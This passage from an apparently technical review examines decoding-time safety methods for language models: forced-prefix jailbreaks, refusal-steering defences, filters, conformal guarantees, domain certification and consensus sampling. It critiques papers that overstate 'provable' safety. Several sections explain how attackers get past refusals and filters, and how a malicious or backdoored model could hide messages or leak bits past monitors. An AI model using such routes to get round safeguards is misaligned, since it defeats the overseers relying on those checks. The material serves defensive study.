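The model answered harmful requests even though its internal numbers still distinguished them from harmless ones. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these numbers, to tell the two kinds of request apart. The probe gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 to harmless requests. The forced opening couldn't have changed these scores, because the probe reads numbers that the model computes before it processes the opening.

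Kwon then tested how the opening influences the text that follows. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation for each new token draw on earlier tokens. Kwon cut the attention links from the first few generated tokens back to the forced opening. As a control, he cut links to other parts of the prompt that carried the same total attention.

| Condition (Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained) | Replies that refused | Replies with harmful content |
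|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 3% | 51% |
| Early links to the opening cut | 24% | 18% |
| Early links to other text cut | 1% | 50% |
| Later links to the opening cut | 4% | 53% |

The opening mainly affected the tokens soon after it. Cutting later tokens' attention to the opening changed almost nothing. Most replies still didn't refuse when the tokens soon after the opening couldn't attend to it, so attention to the opening is only part of the mechanism.

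In the same experiment on the base version of the model, which had no safety training, the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A larger base model gave similar results. Kwon concludes that the opening works mostly through ordinary text continuation, with a small additional effect from safety training.

A forced refusal probably works in the same way, although Kwon didn't test one. That would explain why Qi's base models usually continued a refusal without any safety training. It would also explain why a refusal can lose its effect. If the model has learned to follow refusals with answers, or if the first words after the refusal lead towards an answer, the harmful text becomes the more likely continuation.

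### Teaching a model to stop partway

If a model could refuse at any point in a reply, the opening would matter less. Yuan and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called DeRTa. Each training example has a harmful request q, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training minimises

−log P(r | q, h1 … hk) − sum over every position t of log P("sorry" | q, h1 … ht−1)

The first part trains the model to write a full refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random. The second part trains it to predict "sorry" as the next token at every point in the harmful answer. Neither part trains the model to write the harmful tokens.

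Human judges assessed the replies to six kinds of attack. On Llama 3 70B, the attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa, while the average score on helpfulness tests barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4. The two most effective attacks still succeeded 21.5% and 24% of the time after DeRTa. Qi and colleagues had proposed a simpler version of the method, with one switch from harmful text to refusal in each example, but Yuan and colleagues found that it didn't protect well enough against several of the attacks.

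A newer training method, from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), also suppresses unsafe text beyond the opening of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, its suppression was 2.7 times as strong as a standard method's, averaged over three models.

Both methods change the model's weights, so they aren't inference-time controls. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) present a defence that leaves the weights unchanged and acts on the model's activations as it generates text. They tracked two signals inside the model, one associated with refusing and one with recognising harm. When an attacker forced the start of a harmful reply, both signals weakened over the course of the forced text. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal remained above it. This fits Kwon's finding that a model can recognise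 harm without refusing.

J-Anchor records both signals just before the reply begins. If they are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal and pushes the signal back up whenever it falls too low, both during the forced text and afterwards. Yang and colleagues tested it on 313 harmful requests with a short forced opening and a 500-token one. The table shows how often the model went on to write harmful text.

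| Model | Short opening, no defence | Short opening, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

The reductions are large, but the evidence that the refusal signal caused them is weaker for Gemma. Pushing Gemma's internal numbers in random directions also lowered its rate of harmful replies to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance may have been enough to stop the harmful text. On the other three models, random pushes left between 34.5% and 80.5% of replies harmful, which supports the claim that the refusal signal matters.

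A defence of this kind can also make a model refuse too often. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, J-Anchor raised refusals from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma and from 6.0% to 6.4% for Qwen3.5, but did not raise them for Llama. An earlier method, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a reply, which makes it much easier to tell from the model's internal activations at that point whether the text is harmful. In Yang's tests, both versions of this method also stopped most attacks, but one refused 38% to 48% of the harmless requests, and the other refused 8% on Llama and 60% on Gemma.

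J-Anchor's results support a claim about how the tested models behave. The defence works as well as it does because, in those models, a high refusal signal usually comes with an actual refusal. A worst-case model could keep its refusal signal high and still write harmful text.

### Forcing the first thought

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so developers can also force the opening of the reasoning, and the forced text need not be a refusal. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) begins the reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first". One version of the method forces this sentence as a prefix, with no further training. The main version trains the model to write the sentence itself when a request is harmful, and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained.

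The table below shows how the trained version affected an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The last column gives results for the more common approach, training the model to refuse outright.

| Test | Original model | Trained to open with the safety sentence | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests, harmful replies | 37.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Strongest attack, success rate | 95.0% | 26.3% | 88.5% |
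| School and competition mathematics, correct answers | 90.4% | 84.0% | 86.6% |

Training a model to start with a sentence that only raises the subject of safety worked better than training it to refuse, perhaps because the model then used its reasoning to examine the request. The model also repeated the sentence later, although the training covered only the start. The sentence appeared an average of 1.7 times on direct harmful requests and more than eight times under the strongest attack, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time. These rates come from a trained model, so they don't show what forcing the sentence would do in a model without this training.

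*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested forced text without training. The software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning, for example "I am a safe and responsible assistant", and the model continues from there. This increased refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40.0 percentage points on one test and 26.9 on another. Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning worked better than in the middle or at the end.

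The paper's experiments on ordinary instructions show that a forced thought doesn't guarantee compliance. When a user asked for text without commas, for example, the software forced the thought "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Across 500 prompts with similarly checkable instructions, forced thoughts raised the share of fully correct replies by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The best result, 82.4%, came from combining the forced thought with a reminder in the prompt, so more than one reply in six still broke an instruction that the forced thought had just repeated. A mask that blocks every token containing a comma would have guaranteed replies without commas, but no such mask exists for harmful content.

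### What a forced refusal supports

A developer who forces a refusal can guarantee its opening words, and can also claim that forcing them lowered the rate of harmful replies for a particular model on particular requests. When Qi's Llama base model was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. This second claim is about the model's behaviour, and Tian's fine-tuned model shows how badly it could fail after the weights change.

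To support such a claim, the developer needs to run the same requests with and without the forced opening and have someone judge each reply in full. A developer who tested only the forced version would credit the opening with refusals that the model would have written anyway. Qi's safety-trained Llama wrote no harmful replies in either condition, so the forced opening had no measurable benefit for that model and those requests.

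The result applies only to requests like those in the sample, so attackers' requests need a separate test. Both tests should use the exact refusal sentence that the software inserts, including the full stop, because one extra word changed Llama's rate from 16.4% to 5.4%.

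## Can anything be guaranteed about the content of an output?

Forcing a refusal guarantees only the words of the refusal. Some other methods prove something about the content of a whole output, but each proof depends on something outside the text, such as a formal specification, a filter's error rates, a sample of prompts or a trusted model.

### Checkers that verify a property

Grammar masks enforce the form of an output, but programming languages also have typing rules that a context-free grammar can't express. For example, a function that takes text must not receive a number. A type checker tests whether code obeys these rules, and a sound checker accepts only code that does. Software that releases only code accepted by a sound checker therefore guarantees that the code is well-typed, whichever model wrote it.

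Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a check into the generation of TypeScript code. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes a string. A grammar mask would allow the model to continue with `, 10)` because the punctuation is legal, but the program wouldn't compile. The type-checking decoder searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string. It finds `.toString()`, so it allows that and blocks `, 10)`. As with a grammar mask, the guarantee covers every program that the model finishes. The search misses some legal continuations, so the decoder blocks some correct code.

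Across six open models, 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. On two sets of programming tasks, the decoder reduced compile errors by 75% and 52%. Many of the remaining errors came from programs the model never finished writing, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, when the decoder blocked CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding operations without completing the statement. A developer can avoid these errors by withholding unfinished programs, but some users will then receive no program.

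The decoder supports only part of TypeScript, so the researchers used it only to redo programs that had failed to compile without it. The results show how well it repairs failures but not how much correct code it would block if it ran on every request.

Well-typed code can still do the wrong thing. With the decoder, only 2 of the 636 programs that Qwen2.5 32B wrote for one set of tasks failed to compile, but about 18% failed their functional tests. In another example, a model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor but omitted the return value for when the search found none. The decoder forced it to add a statement, and it correctly added `return 1`, but the type checker would also have accepted `return 7`.

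A proof checker can verify much more than types. The model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and the checker verifies each step. This works even for properties that no program can decide in general, such as whether code eventually stops running, because the checker only has to check the proof it is given. However, the software also rejects correct programs when the model can't find a proof for them.

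A checker can guarantee only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the worst possible model could submit that program with a valid proof. The developer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody has written an adequate specification for harmless text or sound medical advice, so checkers can't guarantee either.

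### Filters that miss some cases

For properties such as harm, developers use classifiers, which make mistakes. Let p be the share of drafts that are harmful, b the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and g the share of harmless drafts that it wrongly blocks. The filter releases a share pb of all drafts that is harmful and a share (1 − p)(1 − g) that is harmless, so

harm rate among released texts = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − g))

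Suppose that 2% of drafts are harmful, and that the filter misses 10% of these and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. A million drafts then divide as follows:

| | All drafts | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmless | 980,000 | 931,000 | 49,000 |

Of the 933,000 released texts, 2,000 are harmful, or about 0.2%. That is roughly a ninth of the original rate. Almost three quarters of the blocked drafts were harmless.

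The formula gives no guarantee that holds by construction, because p depends on the model. With the worst possible model, p is 1, and every released text is harmful if the filter misses anything. The miss rate can also change. If attackers find wordings that raise it to 95%, the filter passes harmful and harmless drafts equally often, and the harm rate returns to 2%.

Some content is undetectable by any practical filter. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that a model can hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text or images so that no efficient test can tell the result from normal output. Similar results apply to security flaws planted in long programs. A filter that can't tell such outputs from normal ones has b = 1 − g, and the formula reduces to p.

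Retrying after a rejection can make a harmful reply more likely to be released for individual prompts. Suppose the model always responds to a certain prompt with a harmful reply, and the filter misses 10% of harmful replies. A single attempt releases a harmful reply 10% of the time. If the software makes up to 20 attempts and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The average harm rate can be low even when such prompts exist, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

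### What a clean test proves

Developers have to estimate all these rates from tests. The simplest result is a test with no failures, as in the example of 3,000 flagged requests without a harmful continuation. For n independent tests, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound r on the failure rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which still allows 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

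Rare failures are also easy to miss when a developer tests many prompts a few times each. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues consider a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once in a million attempts in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025). A test that samples ten replies to this prompt would find an unsafe one only about once in 100,000 tests.

### Deleting claims until the rest is probably true

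A different approach is to choose a tolerated error rate first and then adjust the output to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses checked examples to set a threshold. Their method deletes doubtful claims from a model's answers:

1. GPT-4 answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
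2. The software scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five alternative answers support it.
3. People check the claims in the answers to n sample questions. For each question, the developer records the lowest threshold from which upwards all the remaining claims are true.
4. The developer sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated error rate.
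5. For every new question, the software deletes the claims that score below this threshold and merges the rest into an answer.

The theorem states that an answer to a new question contains only true claims with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new question also has a lowest safe threshold, although it is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the sample questions, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order, so the chance that it is no higher than the threshold in position k is k / (n + 1). With 50 sample questions and a tolerated error rate of 20%, k is 41 and the probability is 41/51, or 80.4%.

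The proof holds even if the model or the scores are poor. Poor scores raise the threshold, so the software deletes more of each answer. On short biographies, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's answers were entirely true, and deleting about half of the claims raised that share to 80%. On questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by about the same amount.

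An output can be entirely true without answering the question. In one example, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong and gave 3i. The software deleted the wrong step and the conclusion, so the user received i + i⁻²⁵ + i, in which the hardest term still had to be evaluated.

The guarantee is an average over questions like those in the sample, as Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge. Suppose one group of users asks 90% of the questions and another asks 10%, and the system's answers are entirely true 85% of the time for the first group and 35% of the time for the second. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, so the system meets an 80% target even though most answers to the second group contain an error. If the second group later asks most of the questions, the system will no longer meet the target.

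An attacker can deliberately break the assumption that new questions resemble the sample. When the score counts agreement among alternative answers, a mistake that the model makes every time gets the highest score. An attacker who asks only questions that trigger such mistakes can get a false answer almost every time without contradicting the theorem.

The 80% is also an average over possible samples, so a developer who sets the threshold from one small sample may end up above or below the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into 25 for setting the threshold and 25 for testing, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that variation is noise from testing on so few questions.

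### What happens when the answers change

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the assumption matters. They gave models reference texts to answer from, then filtered the answers with the conformal method.

In one test, Qwen3 4B wrote the answers, but the threshold was based on claims written by GPT-4. The share of entirely true answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large on mathematics. A developer who upgrades the model without collecting new samples creates the same mismatch.

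In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of entirely true answers dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers too brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scores couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones, so the threshold rose until it removed both.

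The theorem counts an empty reply as entirely true, so a system can reach any target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many replies kept at least one claim, and whether the reply still contained enough to answer the question. These figures were often low at strict targets. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as the large ones, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

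### Predicting the first unsafe reply

The same statistics can bound how many times a user can safely press "regenerate". Davidov and colleagues count the replies to a prompt up to the first one that an automatic audit flags as unsafe. Developers can sample only a limited number of replies, so for many prompts they know only that none of those was flagged. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and the paper adapts the methods they use to handle it.

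One method trains a model to predict a number L for each prompt, then adjusts the predictions with calibration prompts. The goal is for the first unsafe reply to come no earlier than reply number L for 90% of new prompts. Replies to the same prompt may influence each other, but the proof requires the prompts to be drawn independently from one population. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 10% of prompts. Even the first reply to one of these may be unsafe, and an attacker would look for them. "Unsafe" means whatever the audit flags, so harm that the audit misses doesn't count.

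The theorem also subtracts a margin from the 90%. In its informal statement, the margin is

√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / m)

where m is the number of calibration prompts, δ is the chance that the calibration sample is misleading, and γ is the largest weight that any prompt can receive. A γ of 10 means that some prompts had only a one-in-ten chance of being sampled as often as the prediction required. With 1,000 calibration prompts and δ at 5%, the margin is then 78 percentage points, which reduces the promise from 90% to 12%. With γ at 1 it is about 14 points. This is a worst case, and actual coverage may be much closer to the target, but it explains why Davidov and colleagues designed their sampling plan to keep the weights small.

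### Testing the prompt that the user sent

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, avoids averaging over prompts. When a request arrives, the system samples several replies to that very prompt, and a verifier marks each one as valid or invalid. If R is the true rate of invalid replies to this prompt and r is the rate among the first n samples, the paper's upper bound is

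R ≤ r + √(ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n))

where δ is the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong. Once the bound falls to the tolerated rate, the system sends the user the next reply it generates. If the samples show that the rate is too high, or if the system reaches its sampling limit, it sends nothing.

This guarantee holds even for unusual prompts, because the system tests the attacker's own prompt. It requires a correct verifier and independent samples, which rules out always taking the most probable token. If the verifier accepts a false statement, that statement counts as valid under the bound. An attacker can also resend a bad prompt, and with δ at 5%, the theorem allows up to a 1 in 20 chance of wrong approval on each attempt.

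The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. The experiments used an error rate of 40%, which would be acceptable in few applications. For a rate of 1%, the formula requires more than 32,000 valid replies in a row before the user sees anything.

The reported results also don't fit the formula. At a tolerated rate of 40% and δ = 5%, the formula requires at least 17 samples to approve a prompt, even if all of them are valid. The paper reports an average of 9.3 samples for its easy questions, all of which the system approved. The experiment therefore can't have used the formula as printed, and the absence of invalid replies among the approved ones is weak evidence for the method.

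### Holding a large model to a small one

A bound can also hold for every prompt without any sampling at run time, if the developer compares each reply with a model that never sees the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this to keep a chatbot on its subject. They train a small "guide" model only on text about that subject, such as medicine. The large model then writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the software computes the probability of that reply under both models. It releases the reply only if

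L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where L is the large model's probability, G is the guide's, and k sets how far the two may differ per token. After a rejection the software tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability that the system outputs y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the system outputs y with probability L(y | x) if y passes the test and with probability 0 if it doesn't. In both cases the probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so over T attempts it is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

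The bound does not depend on the prompt or the large model, so it would hold even if the worst possible model replaced the large one. If the replacement gave a high probability to text about tax fraud, the guide would give the same text a tiny one, and the reply would fail the test.

Suppose the large model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is about medicine and 0.01 if it isn't. The two models differ by a factor of 2 per token on medical replies and 10 on others. With k = 2, the test allows a factor of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the medical reply and rejects the other. With one attempt allowed, the probability of returning the off-topic reply is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

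Emde and colleagues tested a medical system with Llama 3 8B as the large model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. To bring the bound below 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic text in their test set, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% at a bound of 1 in 10 billion. These scores only estimate what users would get, because they combine the large model's choice of the right option with a separate check of whether the system would accept a reference answer.

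The bound applies to each text separately. If an attacker would accept any of 10,000 wordings, each with a probability just under 1 in 100,000, the chance of getting one of them could still be almost 10%. The number of possible off-topic texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can list them all, so Emde and colleagues check the bound on a finite set.

Hiding the prompt from the guide protects the guide from manipulation, but it also prevents the guide from checking whether a reply fits the question. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot when a user asks how often a tax report is due, but the system might give the same answer to a user who asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so fluent medical text that recommends a dangerous dose could pass. The guarantee limits off-topic text, but it doesn't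 ensure that medical answers are true or safe.

### Requiring several models to agree

Domain certification relies on one trusted model. Kalai and colleagues' method, consensus sampling, works with several models of which at least some are safe, and the developer needn't know which ones. Given k models, of which at least s are safe, it proceeds as follows:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a reply.
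2. All k models compute the probability that they would have written it.
3. The software releases the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it doesn't release the reply, it starts again. After R rounds without a release, it abstains.

If two of three models are safe, and the three assign a reply probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the software releases it with probability 0.025 / 0.03, or 83%. If a malicious model assigns a text probability 1 and the other two each assign it one in a trillion, the software releases it with a probability of about three in a trillion.

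For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the system releases one of them is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models produce one. In any one round, the chance that a particular text is drawn and then released is the average of all k models' probabilities for that text, multiplied by the release ratio. This product equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, so it can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe texts and over R rounds gives the bound. If the safe models each produce unsafe output once in a million replies and R is 10, the limit is 1 in 100,000, whatever the other models do.

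The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write one down. It also covers hidden messages that no filter could find, because the method uses the models' probabilities instead of inspecting the text. But enough of the models must be safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models, while the same jailbreak often works on many models.

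The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that reply. Z is larger when the safe models tend to write the same things. With three models, two of them safe, a 20% overlap between the safe ones means the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds. Guaranteeing a probability below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the limit on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk.

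The overlap can become tiny for long texts. Suppose two models share 90% of their probability at each token and put the other 10% on different tokens. After 100 tokens their overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the system would abstain nearly every time. The method therefore suits short answers with few possible wordings, such as yes or no, better than essays.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its images. Picking a source at random would have released such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, but 30 prompts without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, so the theorem is a better reason for confidence. The two safe sources were the same image model, which makes their overlap as large as possible. For that set-up, the abstention formula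 gives the rates in the last column.

| Rounds allowed | Abstentions observed | Abstentions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so small leaks can add up across replies. With R rounds, a malicious model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each reply, which is 2 bits for three rounds. The hidden number in the experiment had 67 bits, so leaking all of it would take at least 34 replies, which a busy chatbot writes very quickly.

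*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the software makes a shortlist of the rejected replies and sends one of them. This adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the reply chosen this way is unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which is reasonable only if the models overlap enough or the number of rounds is very large. With Z at 0.01 and 10 rounds, the software sends a rejected reply 90% of the time.

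With three models, two of them safe, the rule selects the shortlisted reply that receives the highest probability from any single model. A malicious model that gives its own text probability 1 therefore wins whenever that text reaches the shortlist. Another objection in the paper is that unsafe models can weaken the original method by colluding. They can cause more abstentions by giving low probabilities to good replies, but the original limit on risk holds however they behave.

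## How do safety papers overstate what their decoding methods guarantee?

A proof about a model's output depends on definitions and assumptions that titles and abstracts rarely have room for. A reader who sees "certified" or "provably" in a title may therefore expect more than the theorem supports. The reader can check such a claim against the paper's definition of "safe", its assumptions and what its tests measured.

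### A budget for harm

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* that their decoding method, InferenceGuard, "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely". In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability exactly 1. Ji and colleagues explain it as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker, and they don't say what has to grow for the probability to approach 1.

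InferenceGuard keeps a running total of harm. A cost model, which is a separate model trained to score how harmful a text is, assigns a cost c to each new token. Every reply starts with a budget of 10, and the software updates the remaining budget z after each token:

z₀ = 10, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Since γ is 0.999, dividing by it changes little, so the remaining budget z is roughly 10 minus the costs so far. If three tokens cost 2, 3 and 6, the budget falls to about 8, then 5, then −1. A reply counts as safe if the budget doesn't run out.

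In their proof, Ji and colleagues attach an infinite penalty to every reply that exhausts its budget. Any way of choosing tokens with even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a reply would therefore have an infinite average penalty. So if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, it stays within budget with probability 1.

InferenceGuard's proof is sound, but it applies to an ideal method, and the actual program only searches for good replies. The program samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. If none is within the safety budget, it tries a second time and then continues with what it has, so an over-budget reply can reach the user. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, InferenceGuard raised the share of replies within budget from 29.47% to 91.04%. The other 9% were unsafe by the paper's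 own definition. On Beaver-7B-v3, which does have safety training, the share rose from 75.89% to 100%.

Sending a fixed message whenever the budget ran out would have guaranteed by construction that no over-budget reply reached the user.

The definition of "safe" has merits. Ji and colleagues openly state a precise definition, which a theorem needs, and a trained model can detect harm that no list of words would catch. If the cost model were right about every reply, any reply within budget would be safe. They also acknowledge that risks such as adversarial manipulation remain, and they leave open whether the guarantee extends to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

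But the cost model can be wrong. If it gives a polite, accurate explanation of how to poison someone a total cost of 4, the explanation counts as safe under the theorem. Searching makes such errors more likely to matter because it favours low-cost replies and, like retrying after a filter's rejection, gives the cost model many chances to make a rare mistake. With 128 independent harmful drafts, a cost model that underrates 2% of such drafts would let at least one through about 92% of the time.

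The tests couldn't reveal these errors because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results, but they show that a good safety rate can come with useless text. One rival method, when steered by the cost model, kept 98.4% of Beaver's replies within budget, but the replies' average helpfulness score was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for Beaver alone. One of those replies begins "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise".

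Ji and colleagues also assume in their proof that costs are never negative, so the running total can never fall. But their cost model does give negative scores, since they report average costs of −1.01 and −2.94 for InferenceGuard on the two models. A reply could collect −15 from reassuring sentences, then +24 from harmful ones, and still end within the budget at 9.

The evidence supports the claim that InferenceGuard greatly increased the share of replies that a particular cost model rated as within budget. The journal version is titled *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (2026), and with the added "On", the title describes a topic instead of a result.

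### Proving something about a classifier

Ji's theorem limits a cost model's scores, but the paper's title promises safety. Other papers likewise treat the scores of other classifiers as measures of safety. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) promises "Certified Safe LLM Generation" in its subtitle. Its software checks a reply after roughly every sentence with a guardrail model, a classifier that estimates the probability that the text is safe. If the guardrail flags the latest sentence, the software deletes it and the language model writes another.

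Some safety papers define risk as 1 minus the probability that a guardrail assigns to "safe". They use a sample of prompts to calculate an upper limit on the average risk at a chosen confidence level, much as conformal methods do. Their tests then compare this limit with the average risk calculated from the same guardrail's scores, so the tests don't check whether the guardrail is right.

A low limit on the guardrail's score can leave a lot of harm. Suppose that the guardrail gives a share d of harmful replies a risk of 1, and gives all other replies a risk of 0. If the certified limit is r, then

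true share of harmful replies ≤ r / d

With a limit of 0.10 and a guardrail that detects half of harmful replies, up to 20% of replies could be harmful. If attackers find wordings that reduce detection to one in ten harmful replies, every reply could be harmful without exceeding the limit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the certification "heavily depends on the quality and coverage of these components", and that new kinds of queries or attacks may compromise safety.

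According to the abstract, the paper also proves that the method can "asymptotically control safety risk to any desired level", but none of its three theorems involves a limit. The closest theorem covers only the settings that pass a statistical test at the desired level, so it guarantees nothing if no setting passes.

Another theorem is wrong as stated. According to it, deleting only the latest flagged sentence gives the same distribution of replies as writing whole replies and discarding the flagged ones. A two-sentence reply is enough to show the difference. Suppose the model opens equally often with one of two harmless sentences, A or B. The second sentence is safe 10% of the time after A and always safe after B. This example satisfies the theorem's assumption that a flagged opening can't become acceptable later.

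If the software discards whole replies, A opens about 9% of the remaining ones (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5)). If it deletes only the second sentence and tries again, A stays in place and opens 50% of the replies. A grammar mask distorts a model's probabilities in the same way, because it keeps an opening even when few of its possible endings are valid.

This distortion lets more harmful replies through when the guardrail makes mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses 10% of unsafe sentences and never blocks a safe one. About 8% of the released replies are harmful if the software discards whole replies, compared with about 24% if it replaces only the latest sentence.

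Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) base their safety claim in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* on test results rather than a proof. In the abstract, they write that their method "can neutralize every safety-flagged response on standard safety benchmarks", but in the introduction they write that it "nearly eliminates every safety-flagged completion". A developer who reads only the abstract would expect no failures.

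Their method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token of the prompt:

1. The software adds small random changes to the embeddings, and the model writes a reply to each altered version.
2. OpenAI's moderation service scores every reply for several kinds of harm, and the software takes the highest score.
3. The software estimates which direction of change lowers that score and shifts the embeddings that way.
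4. It repeats this up to ten times, and stops early if the score falls below 0.1.

The same moderation service guides these changes and is used to flag replies in the test, so a reply whose harm it underrates would pass both the optimisation and the test. The replies were also only 128 tokens long. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that this is enough because any harmful passage within those tokens raises the score, but their argument doesn't cover harm that starts later.

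The paper is careful about its mathematics. Its error bound for step 3 assumes that the score changes smoothly with the embeddings, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can verify this when the model and the service are black boxes. It adds that taking the highest score breaks the assumption anyway. The evidence for the method therefore comes from tests of its behaviour, which are fairly broad, covering five models, 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 400 direct ones.

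Two papers on copyright similarly claim more in their titles than they prove. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) has "Provably Reducing Copyright Risk" in its subtitle, but its theorem only limits how far the output distribution can move from that of a reference model assumed to be safe. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) certifies only that software will find long verbatim quotations.

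| Source | Claim in the title or abstract | What the proof covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely" | An ideal method stays within a cost budget | The ideal method has a finite average penalty |
| Kang and colleagues | "Certified Safe LLM Generation" | A limit on the guardrail's average risk score | New prompts resemble the sample |
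| Saglam and Kalogerias | "can neutralize every safety-flagged response" | Nothing about safety, only the accuracy of one estimate | The score changes smoothly with the embeddings |
| *Anchored Decoding* | "Provably Reducing Copyright Risk" | A limit on the distance from a reference model | The reference model is safe |
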